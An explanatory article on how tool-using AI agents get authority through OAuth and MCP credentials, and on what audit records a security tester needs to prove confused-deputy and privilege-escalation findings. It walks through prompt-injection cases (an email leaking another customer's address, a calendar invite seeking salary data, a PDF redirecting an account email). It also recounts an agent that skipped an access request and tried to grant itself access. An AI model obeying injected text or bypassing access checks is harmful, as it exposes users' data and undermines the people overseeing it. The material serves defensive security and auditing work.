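# Whose authority an AI agent used: delegated identity and authorization decisions in agent traces

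## How an AI agent's tool call gets its authority

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out on other computer systems. It acts through tools, which are functions such as "send an email" or "look up a customer", each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. Most useful tools connect to a service that requires a credential, such as a password, key or token. A call to one of these tools runs with the permissions attached to that credential, which may not belong to the person who asked for the work.

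A security tester reporting an agent's action as a flaw has to show who asked for it, whose authority the agent used, and whether any component checked that the requester was entitled to the result. In ordinary software, one signed-in user is often responsible for every step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that with agents, the party that chooses the action, the user who requested the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Each can be a principal, meaning a person, agent or service whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit.

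### One call, from request to database

Suppose Dana works in customer support. Her company's rules let her read customer records but not delete them, by any route. The company has given its support staff an agent, and Dana asks it to tidy up customer 12345. The agent calls a delete tool in the customer database.

Dana is the initiating user, the person whose request started the agent's task. She has signed in, so the agent's software has her identity. Her request to tidy up is vague, because it could mean correcting a street name, merging a duplicate or removing the record. Surapani and colleagues observe that instructions of this kind express a goal but set no limits that a machine could check, such as which operations are allowed, on which records and for how long.

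The software sends Dana's message to the language model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a short structured text that names the delete tool and customer 12345. This text is only a proposal, and nothing happens in the database unless other software decides to act on it. Training and instructions can make a model less likely to propose a forbidden deletion, but Surapani and colleagues do not count them as a permission check because they work only some of the time and leave no evidence that anyone applied a rule.

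The proposal then goes to the runtime, the program that runs the agent and connects the model to everything else. The runtime turns the proposal into a request, attaches a credential and sends the request to a tool server. Many agents make this connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for reaching tools and services. The tool server translates the request into a database command and sends it to the database, often with a different credential. The database then deletes the record or refuses the command. Real deployments can be more complicated. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes typical deployments in which a user's request may pass through several clients and tool servers, with more than one service issuing credentials.

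Any of these components could check whether the deletion is allowed. An enforcement point is the component that lets a call through or stops it according to the decision. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places to put one, and for Dana's call they differ a good deal:

- A filter beside the model has the tool's name and the customer number to work with. It may lack facts about the record, and a call that reaches the tool by another path misses the filter entirely.
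- A check in the runtime has the most context, because the runtime holds Dana's request and the steps taken so far. It works only within that one agent framework.
- A wrapper around the tool can reject particular arguments, or all deletions, but it does not cover side effects hidden inside the tool.
- The tool server, or a gateway in front of it, can examine the credential and the requested operation. It may have no information about the task.
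- A sandbox can cut a program off from files or the network. It cannot apply a rule about what support staff may do.
- The database can stop the deletion whatever happened upstream, but often it receives only the identity of the credential's holder.

Checks near the model have more context but less power to stop a call than checks near the data. Surapani and colleagues draw this conclusion from a review of 89 sources, not from their own tests, but it follows fairly directly from which component holds which information.

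None of the six has to exist, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the credentials section of the July 2026 specification, makes authorization optional. When a tool server runs as a local process and communicates with the agent over standard input and output, the specification recommends skipping the authorization procedure and taking credentials from the environment, which in practice means whatever keys someone has stored in that machine's settings.

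### Tokens, scopes and audiences

Tool servers that check credentials mostly use OAuth, a family of standards for giving an application limited access to a service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice OAuth replaced, in which people gave their passwords to third-party applications. Each application then had more access than it needed, and a user could cut one off only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

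OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that a caller gets from an authorization server and presents to a service. In Hardt's example, a printing company fetches a customer's photos from a storage site. The customer approves the access at the authorization server, and the printing company gets a token without ever handling the password. The storage site is the resource server, which holds the data and checks tokens. In Dana's case, the company's sign-in system can act as the authorization server, and the customer database is a resource server.

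A token usually comes with a scope, a label for a class of permitted operations, such as files.read. Scopes are coarse, so one that covers deleting records does not identify customer 12345, the purpose of the deletion, or the person who wanted it. An agent whose token has this scope may request deletions, but the database must still decide whether this particular deletion is allowed.

A token also has an audience, which is the service it was issued for and the only one that should accept it. MCP treats the tool server as a resource server, so the tool server must reject tokens issued for any other service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids token passthrough, in which the tool server forwards the token it received to another service. If the tool server needs to call the database, it must use a separate token from the database's own authorization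 server.

The MCP rule is sensible but awkward for a tester, because Dana's single request now uses two credentials, and the one that reaches the tool server may name her while the one that reaches the database does not. The rule requires the second token to be separate but doesn't specify whom it must name. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, South (2025) reported that MCP had not fully standardised this second connection and that implementers often built their own solutions.

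Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorization decides whether that caller may take a particular action. MCP's error codes roughly follow this distinction. A server returns 401 when a token is missing or invalid, and 403 when the token is valid but its permissions are insufficient. A valid token therefore proves that the call came from a known party, but not that the party may make this particular call about customer 12345.

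### Four ways to credential Dana's call

The runtime and the tool server between them can present the deletion to the database on four kinds of credential.

| Arrangement | Credential | Identity that reaches the database | Can the database apply Dana's own permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | A service account, key or token that the agent uses for all its users | The shared account | No |
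| Impersonation | Dana's own token | Dana | Yes |
| Delegation | A token naming Dana and the agent | Dana, with the agent acting for her | Yes, and limits on the agent as well |
| Agent's own identity | A token issued to the agent, with no user | The agent | No |

Shared credentials are popular because they make things work quickly. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes the temptation to let an agent use an administrator's account so that a demonstration works. The problem appears later, when someone asks why a change happened and the log contains only a service account. In Dana's company, the shared account can delete records because supervisors use the same agent and need to delete them. Her deletion therefore succeeds, but the database's log doesn't include her name.

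With impersonation, the agent calls with a credential that names only the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, strictly defines an impersonator as having another person's rights within some limits and being "indistinguishable" from that person within them. If Dana's agent tries to delete a customer's record and Dana lacks permission to do so, a properly configured database checks her permissions and refuses. That protects the record, but the log shows Dana attempting the deletion, which she never knowingly did. South's white paper found that agents often use impersonation and argued that delegation should replace it.

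Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the user and the agent acting for the user. The database can refuse a request because Dana lacks permission or because the company never lets agents delete anything. In either case, its log can distinguish the agent's attempt from Dana's own work. The tool server can get such a token through the exchange that Jones and colleagues specify, in which it sends the token it received to an authorization server and gets back a new one for the database. However, naming the agent is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to issue a token with both names, so evidence of an exchange does not show that delegation took place.

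The agent can also call as itself. Hardt describes OAuth client credentials, which an application uses when it acts on its own behalf or under an earlier arrangement. They suit a nightly job that removes duplicates, where no user is involved, but are a poor fit for Dana's request because they don't identify her. The database receives the same identity in both cases, so a log entry with no user could come from a scheduled job or from a user's request that reached the database without the user's identity. If the credential is shared, the call may also have come from another program using the same key.

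Standards bodies still consider the choice among these arrangements open. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to handle "on behalf of" access and how to bind an agent's actions to a human's authorization. It did so in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and received more than 600 responses. NIST's follow-up in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these principles every agent has an accountable identity distinct from the people it works for, and NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

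### Confused deputies and privilege escalation

If Dana's deletion goes through on the shared account, the customer loses a record even though every credential was valid. This kind of failure is called a confused deputy, a term older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had a licence to write files in its own directory so it could store usage statistics. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

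According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, its own licence and the user, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its own authority for a party not entitled to the result. Dana's agent is one because it used the shared account's power to delete for someone who may only read. Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, so that a write on the user's authority would fail if the user lacked permission. A delegation token similarly brings Dana's permissions into the decision.

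Privilege escalation is the broader term for when a principal performs an operation or obtains data that its permissions do not allow. Dana's deletion on the shared account is a privilege escalation through a confused deputy, but escalation can also happen without one. Suppose the agent presents Dana's own token, and the database deletes the record because a developer forgot to make it check her role. The call carried only Dana's authority, and the fault lies entirely in the database. The finding and the repair therefore differ from those in the shared-account case, although the customer's loss is the same.

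An agent can try to bypass an access control even without an attacker. Vuppala recounts a test in which a tester told an agent that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent was supposed to file an access request, but it skipped that step and tried to grant the access itself. This is one practitioner's anecdote, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that ordinary pressure in a conversation can be enough to cause it.

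The confused deputy can be harder to spot when there is an attacker. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate its caller, but it cannot determine that the instruction came from a stranger's email. If the user is allowed to make payments, a check of the user's permissions would also pass.

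### The records a call leaves behind

Testers usually examine such a call afterward or from outside, so they work from records. One common kind is the trace, which records one run across services. A trace consists of spans, each recording one step of the run. In OpenTelemetry, a widely used tracing system, a span holds a name, start and end times, an identifier for the whole trace and usually the identifier of its parent span, according to the *Traces* documentation. Dana's trace might have a top span for her request, with spans beneath it for the model's reply, the tool call and the database command, if each program passes the trace identifier along.

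Developers can attach further details to a span as attributes, and OpenTelemetry gives a user's ID as an example. Dana's name is in the trace only if someone added it. A finished span's default status means that the step completed without an error, so a successful deletion gets that status whether or not any component checked permissions first.

To examine the permission check itself, a tester needs an authorization decision record, which is a log entry showing that the check ran, its inputs, the rule applied and the result. In Dana's case, it might show that the database checked a request to delete customer 12345 on her behalf, applied the rule that support staff may only read, and refused. The tool server, the gateway and the authorization server may also keep their own logs, which may use different names for the same people and programs.

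At the moment of the call, the runtime has Dana's request, the authorization server has the terms of the token, and the database has the identity it received and the outcome of any check it ran. Whether a tester can report a confused deputy, a privilege escalation or nothing at all depends on which of these facts are kept in the records the tester is given.

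## What a record must contain before a finding can be decided

A finding about Dana's deletion has to identify the rule that the agent's system broke, the component responsible and the evidence for both. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain to support such a finding. It distinguishes auditing, which is reconstructing what happened and checking it against the rules, from auditability, which the system either had or lacked at the time. Even a skilled auditor can't make up for missing evidence if no component kept it.

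### The five parts of an audit verdict

In this framework a verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the record is protected against alteration. Each part depends on a separate property, which Nian and colleagues call a dimension of auditability:

- Action recoverability means that the record contains every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log entry showing that an agent queried a database, without the query or the result, fails this condition.
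- Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes the phases around the action, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final sending, an auditor cannot tell this from an email that went out cleanly the first time.
- Policy checkability means that a program could decide from the record whether the action complied with a rule.
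- Responsibility attribution means that the record connects the program that carried out the action to the person who started the task, through every agent and tool in between.
- Evidence integrity means that nobody could have altered the record unnoticed. The weakest logs have no protection, and somewhat better ones accept only new entries. Stronger logs link their entries with cryptographic fingerprints, so that a change to one entry breaks the links after it, and the strongest carry digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

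A system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a log might contain an entry for every tool call but be nearly useless because each entry holds only the tool's name. Nian and colleagues derive the five properties from the parts of the verdict but do not formally prove that the list is complete. They also give no guidance on how complete a record has to be in practice, and in their experiments they used their own tools to test parts of the scheme, not a whole audit.

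### When more logging does not help

A program can check the rules in this framework, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval", against facts in a log. Each check has three possible results: the action complied, the action broke the rule, or the result is undecidable, which means that the record lacks a necessary fact.

Under Proposition 1 of the paper, a finding is undecidable if any field the rule requires is missing from the records of every step in the run that could help settle it. This condition does not depend on how many events were logged.

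The proof combines every field that survives from every relevant step into one collection. Deciding the rule takes all of the required fields, so the collection must contain each of them. If a required field is missing from every step's record, the rule stays undecided. For the approval rule, a company could log the times, arguments and results of ten thousand tool calls, but if no entry has a field for approvals, the log looks the same whether the user approved all of the calls or none.

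Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, and it follows almost immediately from their definition of "decidable". In practice, whoever designs the log format also determines, perhaps unintentionally, which findings a tester can reach. Later work can only partly repair a bad format. An investigator may be able to infer a missing fact from other surviving material, but not if the fact left no trace. Similarly, signing a log does not show that it was unaltered before it was signed.

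Even when every field is recorded somewhere, the record must also link them. Dana's name may be in the agent's trace and the deletion in the database's log, with nothing to connect the two. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes this problem to the design of ordinary audit logs, which collect facts about single events across many tools but have no built-in way to represent authority passing from one party to another.

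### A test for the classic confused deputy

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) reduces Hardy's compiler story to four conditions: (1) a user lacks permission to perform an operation on a resource, (2) a deputy has that permission, (3) the user sends the deputy a request, and (4) the deputy performs the operation on that resource as a result.

For this finding, a tester must show that the credential's holder may perform operation o on resource r, that the initiating user may not, and that the call succeeded because of the user's request. The causal condition is easy to forget. If Dana asks her agent about customer 12345 and a nightly job on the same shared account deletes the record a minute later, her agent did nothing wrong, because her request didn't cause the deletion.

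To apply the test to Dana's deletion, a tester needs six things from the records:

- the initiating user, with an identifier that links her request to the call at the database
- the holder of the credential that the database accepted, which may differ from the one that the tool server accepted
- the exact operation and resource, including the customer number
- the holder's permissions for that operation and resource at the time of the call
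- Dana's permissions for the same operation and resource at the same time
- the outcome at the database.

The record must contain the holder's permissions, because a successful call doesn't prove that the holder was allowed to make it. A database that skips its permission check will let the call through even if the holder lacks permission, and the finding is then a missing check.

Dana's own permissions need more care than the rest, because Gallo's definition allows a privilege to cover operations that a person may cause as well as those the person may perform directly. A bank's customer, for example, cannot write to the ledger but may order a transfer, which the bank's program carries out with its own access. A tester who compared only raw database permissions would report every such program as a confused deputy. Dana's case is clear because her company forbids her to delete records by any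 route. Where the rules on indirect access are vague, the finding will be open to dispute even if the technical records are perfect.

A tester needs fewer fields to rule out a successful confused deputy than to prove one, because a finding requires every condition to hold and one failed condition rules it out. The tester doesn't need to look up Dana's role if the database refused the deletion, but needs every field on the list if the deletion went through.

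### Two runs with the same trace

Suppose Dana's company sometimes gives a support worker the supervisor's role for a day, including the right to delete records. Dana asks the agent to tidy up customer 12345, and the agent deletes the customer's record through the shared account. The same request and deletion could happen on a day when she is standing in for her supervisor or on a day when she isn't.

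| Field | Safe run | Vulnerable run |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating user | Dana | Dana |
| Request | Tidy up customer 12345 | Tidy up customer 12345 |
| Tool call | Delete customer 12345 | Delete customer 12345 |
| Credential at the database | Shared account | Shared account |
| Span status | No error | No error |
| Added field: may Dana delete this record now? | Yes | No |

Every row above the last is identical across the runs, including the user's name. The finding requires logging her name, but only her permission at the moment of the call distinguishes the runs. By Proposition 1, the rule "delete only when the initiating user may delete" is undecidable on the trace without a field for that permission.

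Looking up Dana's role later is a poor substitute because on Friday she is an ordinary support worker in both versions, so the tester would wrongly report a flaw in the safe run. A dated history of role assignments would settle the question if the company keeps one and its clocks match the agent's. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, is stricter and asks for a trace complete enough that a reviewer never has to consult the live permission system or rerun the task.

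This field is most likely to be missing in systems where a confused deputy is possible, because a database that receives only the shared account doesn't need to look up Dana's permissions. Someone has to add the field deliberately, for instance by having the runtime query the company's role directory before each call. A database that does check Dana's permissions can log them with its decision.

### When the user has permission and the attacker does not

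Dana's agent now has a proper delegation token. She asks it to read the messages from customer 12345 and send a reply. One message contains an instruction to look up the home address of customer 67890 and include it in the reply, and the agent does so. The database and the email service check Dana's permissions and allow both calls, because she may read both records and write to customers. Customer 12345 therefore receives a stranger's home address.

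In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy as an agent that holds legitimate authority but uses it for an attacker's goal because of injected content. The user's permissions are valid throughout, but the attacker is not entitled to the result.

Gallo's four conditions, with Dana as the user, give a definite "no" here, because she was allowed to do everything the agent did. For a tester, this is more dangerous than an undecidable result, which at least shows that something is missing. Researchers also disagree on the name. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a variant of the confused deputy, while *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it separately as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorized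 source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. If a report states whose permission covered the call and where the instruction came from, its finding does not depend on the label.

A second pair of runs shows that more identity data does not help. In the innocent version, customer 67890 has asked Dana to pass the address on, and Dana tells the agent to do it. The user, agent, token, scope, audience, permission decisions, operations, records and outcomes are all the same as in the attack. Any test that uses only those fields must return the same answer for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Gallo similarly argues that two actions by the same principal, with the same token and privilege, can have different causes, and that a rule that depends only on the operation and the resource cannot distinguish them.

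Gallo's remedy is a chain in which each step must prove that it continues the previous one and may keep or reduce the authority it received, but never add to it. No later step can then use a privilege that the original request lacked. In the attack on Dana, this blocks the lookup of customer 67890 if her request carried authority only for customer 12345, but not if it carried authority for everything she may read. Gallo leaves the cryptographic construction of the chain to other work and assumes that nobody can forge it.

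#### Recording where an instruction came from

The missing field is the origin of the instruction, which is harder to record than a name or a role. Siu and colleagues divide the task of identifying it into two functions. Source attribution identifies where each input came from. Ordinary software can log much of this, such as that Dana typed one text and the mail server returned another. Instruction attribution identifies which input contained the instruction that the agent followed. This information is not available anywhere in the system because the model processes all its inputs together. An analyst has to infer it from the model's behaviour. Siu and colleagues present both functions as ideals that define what a security check would need, and do not claim that anyone can build them perfectly.

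*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in its formal definitions, the chain of steps to which a system attributes an effect from the request that actually caused it. A log entry that gives "customer's email" as the origin of a call is therefore an attribution and may be wrong. The log is more useful to a tester if it also lists every input the agent had read by the time of the call, with its source.

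Surapani and colleagues use a hypothetical trace to show how a cautious system could work without knowing the true cause. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The runtime labels the invitation text as untrusted when it arrives. When the agent proposes to fetch the salary data, the enforcement point refuses because the personnel system lies outside the task the user delegated and because the call's arguments derive from untrusted text. It also refuses the outgoing email. Neither refusal requires any component to recognise the request as an attack. The decision record contains the matched rule, the sources that influenced the call and the result.

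This caution also makes harmless actions suspect once an agent has read anything from outside, even a customer's email containing details the agent is supposed to use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between information that influences a decision and information that grants authority. For example, an agent can use a trusted directory as evidence of who the approved recipient is, but the directory cannot authorize a further disclosure. The record therefore has to show both the source of the information and what that source was permitted to authorize.

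### How much would better identity solve?

Some researchers put identity first, with good reason. Tallam imagines a system whose agents are perfectly resistant to injection. One agent reads dataset X, another reads dataset Y, and a third combines the results for a user. The system must still determine whether each agent may read its dataset, whether the user may see the combined answer, and whether the combination reveals something that neither dataset would reveal alone.

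Tallam also reports a failure in a production system where no attacker was involved. A gateway was supposed to confine each user's session to one workspace. When it could not link a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to global authentication, and later requests reached data outside the intended workspace. The fix was to make the request fail instead. This is one incident on one platform, but identity controls exist to catch this kind of routine configuration error.

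Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. If that figure is representative, most organisations could not reliably fill in the first line of the classic confused deputy test. Better identity also limits the damage from prompt injection, since an agent with only Dana's permissions cannot delete anything, whatever instructions the hostile text contains.

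SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes the opposing case. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent changes a customer's email address to one that the attacker controls and triggers a password reset. Every credential is valid and short-lived, and the delegation chain is intact, but the user asked for neither action. Kale argues that authentication, authorization and delegation controls all establish who is making a request, but not whether the user wanted it. *Delegation Without Trust* requires that every agent's authority be traceable to a human grant, and it lists the confused deputy among the threats this addresses. But in both Kale's example and Dana's, the attack succeeds even though the authority is traceable.

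Kale proposes attaching a signed digest to each tool call. The software around the model, not the model itself, makes a fingerprint of the user's request, adds the declared operation and signs the result. The tool then checks that the declared operation matches the one it is about to perform. This would stop the email change, and the digest would be useful evidence afterwards. But it might not protect customer 67890. Dana did ask for a reply, and the digest names the operation without its arguments, so a reply containing a stolen address would still match. Someone also has to decide which operation to declare for a request such as "tidy up".

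The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Tallam states that an attacker can defeat even a perfect authorization architecture by manipulating the agent through content, and Kale wants intent checks in addition to identity controls. They mainly disagree about how narrow a grant can be. If Dana's request gave the agent access only to customer 12345, an ordinary scope check would catch the lookup of 67890, and most of the protection would come from delegation. A scope check alone is enough to reject the salary request in Surapani and colleagues' trace.

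Narrow grants are hard to write in advance, though. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates the task, because the agent discovers what it needs as it works. Companies will tend to grant somewhat broader permissions than the task needs, and injected instructions can use the excess without violating any permission. It is better to start with identity because so many findings depend on it, but identity cannot settle cases where the user's own permissions allow the harmful action.

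### Three proposals for the record

Surapani and colleagues list seven groups of fields to record for each tool call: the task or instruction behind it; the authorization context (the chain of parties, the scope, the token's contents and how long they are valid); the inputs; the outputs; the state of the delegation chain at the time; the permission decision, with its rule and any approval; and links to whatever caused the call. They have not tested the list in an investigation.

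In *SARC* (state, action space, reward and constraints), Besanson (2026) has the designer declare every constraint in advance, including where the system will check it and what happens when it fails. Each trace entry then contains the action, the state before and after it, the constraints evaluated and an attribution record. The attribution record names the chain of people and agents, the agent that planned the action, the agent that executed it, the tool, and the authority in force.

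That authority covers only the actions that every member of the chain may take. If Dana may read and the agent may read and delete, the chain may only read. Besanson intends this rule to prevent a tool from accepting a sub-agent's own broad credentials when the person behind the request has narrower rights, as happens with the shared account in Dana's case.

An auditor can mechanically compare a SARC trace with the declared constraints, without access to the model. The auditor checks whether every applicable constraint was evaluated, whether this happened at a suitable point, whether the response was the declared one, and whether the attribution record is complete. The work is proportional to the number of entries times the number of constraints. Besanson has built a working checker and run it on traces from a simulated procurement task, which tests the mechanism but not its value in a real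 dispute.

The completeness check requires only that the chain's shared authority is not empty. Dana's chain has the authority to read, so her deletion passes this check. The audit can catch the deletion only if the designer has also declared a constraint that the action must lie within the shared authority.

Tallam organises the record around the whole workflow. It must let a reviewer reconstruct who started the task and what that person was then authorized to do; which agent delegated what to which; which agent accessed which data, when, and under what authorization; and which results went into the final answer. The emphasis on combined results is Tallam's own, and it matters when each access was allowed but combining the results was not.

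All three proposals require the initiating person, the chain of agents, the operation and its target, and the authority behind each access. They differ on the field that separated Dana's two runs. Tallam records the user's authorization when the task starts, so it may be out of date by the time of the call. Besanson records authority at the time of execution but merges everyone's permissions, so a tester could see that deletion was not permitted but not whether Dana or the agent lacked permission. Surapani and colleagues record the delegated scope and the decision, but include Dana's own permissions only if the check used them. None of the proposals requires a separate record of the user's and the agent's permissions at the time of the call.

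The papers also treat hostile text differently. Surapani and colleagues include the sources that influenced a call in the record. Besanson tags material from outside and lets constraints refer to the tags, but the attribution record has no field for them. Tallam regards injection as a separate problem. Surapani and colleagues require logs to be protected against tampering, and Tallam mentions tamper-evident receipts as an option. Besanson's eight conditions for a conforming system do not cover later alteration of the trace.

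A record that satisfied all three would hold a great deal of personal data. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log becomes a valuable target, and Nian and colleagues note that it conflicts with privacy laws requiring companies to collect as little data as possible. Neither offers a worked-out solution. A tester with a specific suspicion can work with fewer fields.

### Fields for each finding

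A credential has excess scope if it permits more than the task needs, whether or not anyone misused it. A permission that goes unused in one run is weak evidence of excess, because the agent may take a different path to the same goal next time. To compare the credential with the task, a tester needs a stated limit for the task, which a request in ordinary language does not supply.

It is hard to prove from records that a check never ran, because it may have run without being logged. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage does not distinguish these two cases, and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. SARC's declared constraints help by showing which checks should have run, but the tester still needs reason to believe that the enforcement points log every decision.

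A permission can change between the time the system checks it and the time the agent uses it. Tallam distinguishes checks at the start of a task, at each access and before delivery of the result. A check at the start is simple, but it misses any permission that someone withdraws during the task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can execute one user approval several times, each time with a new single-use token. Each token looks valid on its own. Preventing the repeats required the issuer to keep a count for each approval, and a tester needs that count too.

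Cross-user access arises when one agent serves many people. If a customer asks for an invoice and receives someone else's, the record must show who owns the data as well as who asked. The agent may also have taken the invoice from its memory of an earlier conversation, and then the database log has no entry for the customer who received it. Nian and colleagues cite research in which agents with shared memory passed material from one user to another without an attacker being involved.

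The table lists the fields for each finding, on the assumption that the log is protected against alteration and that its entries share identifiers.

| Finding | What the tester must establish | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classic confused deputy | The credential's holder had permission, the initiating user did not, and the user's request led to a successful call | Initiating user; link from request to call; credential's holder; operation and resource; permissions of both parties at the time of the call; outcome |
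| Confused deputy through injected text | Text from an unauthorized source led the agent to misuse permissions that the user did have | User's request; every input with its source and permitted role; link from inputs to call; operation, arguments and recipient; outcome |
| Excess scope | The credential permitted more than the task required | Scope and actual permissions of the credential; its period of validity; stated limits of the task |
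| Missing check | A rule required a check, and none ran before the call took effect | Applicable rule; enforcement points on the call's path; complete decision records from each; outcome |
| Stale permission | The permission or approval had ended, or its permitted uses had run out, before the call took effect | Times of grant, withdrawal or expiry, last check and effect; approval identifier; permitted and actual number of uses; outcome |
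| Cross-user access | One user obtained or changed another user's data without a right to it | Initiating user; owner of the data; sharing rules at the time; source of the data, including memory; recipient or change made |

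## What OAuth and MCP credentials can say about who is acting

The customer database can log only what it receives in a call or looks up. Most of what it receives about the caller comes from the access token, so the standards that define token fields limit what it can log about Dana and her agent from the call alone. Those standards also make many useful fields optional. They show what a record could contain, but not what deployed servers do.

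### Exchanging one token for another

The main standard for naming two parties in one token is the exchange procedure that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues specify in *RFC 8693*. Suppose the agent's runtime calls the database directly, with no tool server in between. The runtime first requests a new token from the company's authorization server. The request must include a subject token, which represents the person for whom the runtime is requesting access, here Dana. It may also include an actor token, which represents the party that will use the new token, here the support agent. The request can also name the target service and the desired scope. The authorization server validates the tokens, applies the company's policy and returns the new token.

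Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are short, usually signed documents made up of named fields called claims. If the runtime sends only Dana's token, the decoded result might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The claims give the issuer, audience, subject, scope and expiry time, the last in seconds since the start of 1970. This is an impersonation token. If the runtime also sends an actor token, and the authorization server's policy is to name both parties, the result is a delegation token with one more claim:

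```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-agent"
  }
}
```

In both cases the database should reject a request to delete customer 12345, because the scope allows only reading. It can log only Dana's identity from the first token, but both Dana's and the agent's from the second.

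If the database's log is missing, the authorization server's log of the exchange can partly replace it. An appendix to the standard states that delegation is impossible without an actor token, so a request that lacked one should have produced an impersonation token. If the request included an actor token, the issued token still may not name the agent, because naming it is optional, so the tester also needs the issued token's claims.

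An impersonation token can still include the client_id claim, which Jones and colleagues define as identifying the software that requested the token. If the database logs this claim, a tester can see that the token went to the agent's runtime rather than, say, the web page where support staff edit records. But the claim doesn't show which agent used the token, or whether the runtime used it at all, because one runtime may host many agents and a bearer token works for anyone who holds it.

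The subject can also be hard to interpret. The standard advises putting as little personal data in tokens as possible, so the subject may be a pseudonym instead of the user's name. The tester then needs the authorization server's records to connect the pseudonym to Dana.

South argued for delegation in the OpenID Foundation white paper of October 2025, saying that agents should prove what a user has delegated to them while remaining identifiable as separate parties. The two tokens above support that argument, but the benefit is lost if the receiving service, here the database, ignores the actor claim. It will then treat the delegation token as Dana's and write the same log entry as for impersonation. A tester who finds only Dana's name in a log therefore can't conclude that the token named only Dana.

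### What happens to the chain at the tool server

In the usual arrangement, the runtime calls a tool server, which then calls the database. The tool server receives a token that names Dana and the agent, and it exchanges this token for one that the database will accept. The authorization server can preserve the history by nesting one actor claim inside another:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
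  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "customer-tool-server",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. A database that logged the whole claim would record much of the chain of responsibility that Nian and colleagues ask for.

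However, the standard requires a service to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when it makes an access decision. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". Suppose Dana's company has a rule that agents may never delete records. When the agent called the database directly, the database could apply this rule because the agent was the current actor. Now the tool server is the current actor, so a database that follows the standard must disregard the agent.

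The company therefore has to apply the rule one step earlier. The agent is still the current actor in the token that the tool server submits for exchange, so the authorization server can take the agent into account and leave deletion out of the new token's scope. The tool server can also refuse the call. A tester who suspects a missing check on agents should look at both servers before blaming the database.

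The restriction is sensible because the nested history is weak evidence. A signature on the token shows that the authorization server wrote the chain, but the standard doesn't require each party to sign its own step. The server also validates the subject token and the actor token separately, and no rule requires them to come from the same task. Combining a token from Dana's request with an actor token from an unrelated job could therefore produce a chain that records a handover that never happened. An optional may_act claim in Dana's token can limit which parties may act for her, but not which task they act on.

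The old and new tokens are also only loosely connected. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event, so renewing the old token doesn't extend the new one. Whether revoking the old token cancels the new one depends on the product. The standard defines no claim in the new token for the old token's identifier. Only the tool server and the authorization server handle both tokens, so a tester who wants to link the agent's call to the database's log entry will usually need a record from one of them.

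### What a scope leaves out

Even a token that names everyone in the chain may give little information about what they were allowed to do. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, note that a scope can express "read access to the profile" but not a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their extension, Rich Authorization Requests, adds a field called authorization_details, which holds a list of structured permissions. If Dana asks her agent to read the messages from customer 12345 and reply, the grant could be:

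```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "customer_service",
    "actions": ["read", "reply"],
    "identifier": "customer-12345"
  }
]
```

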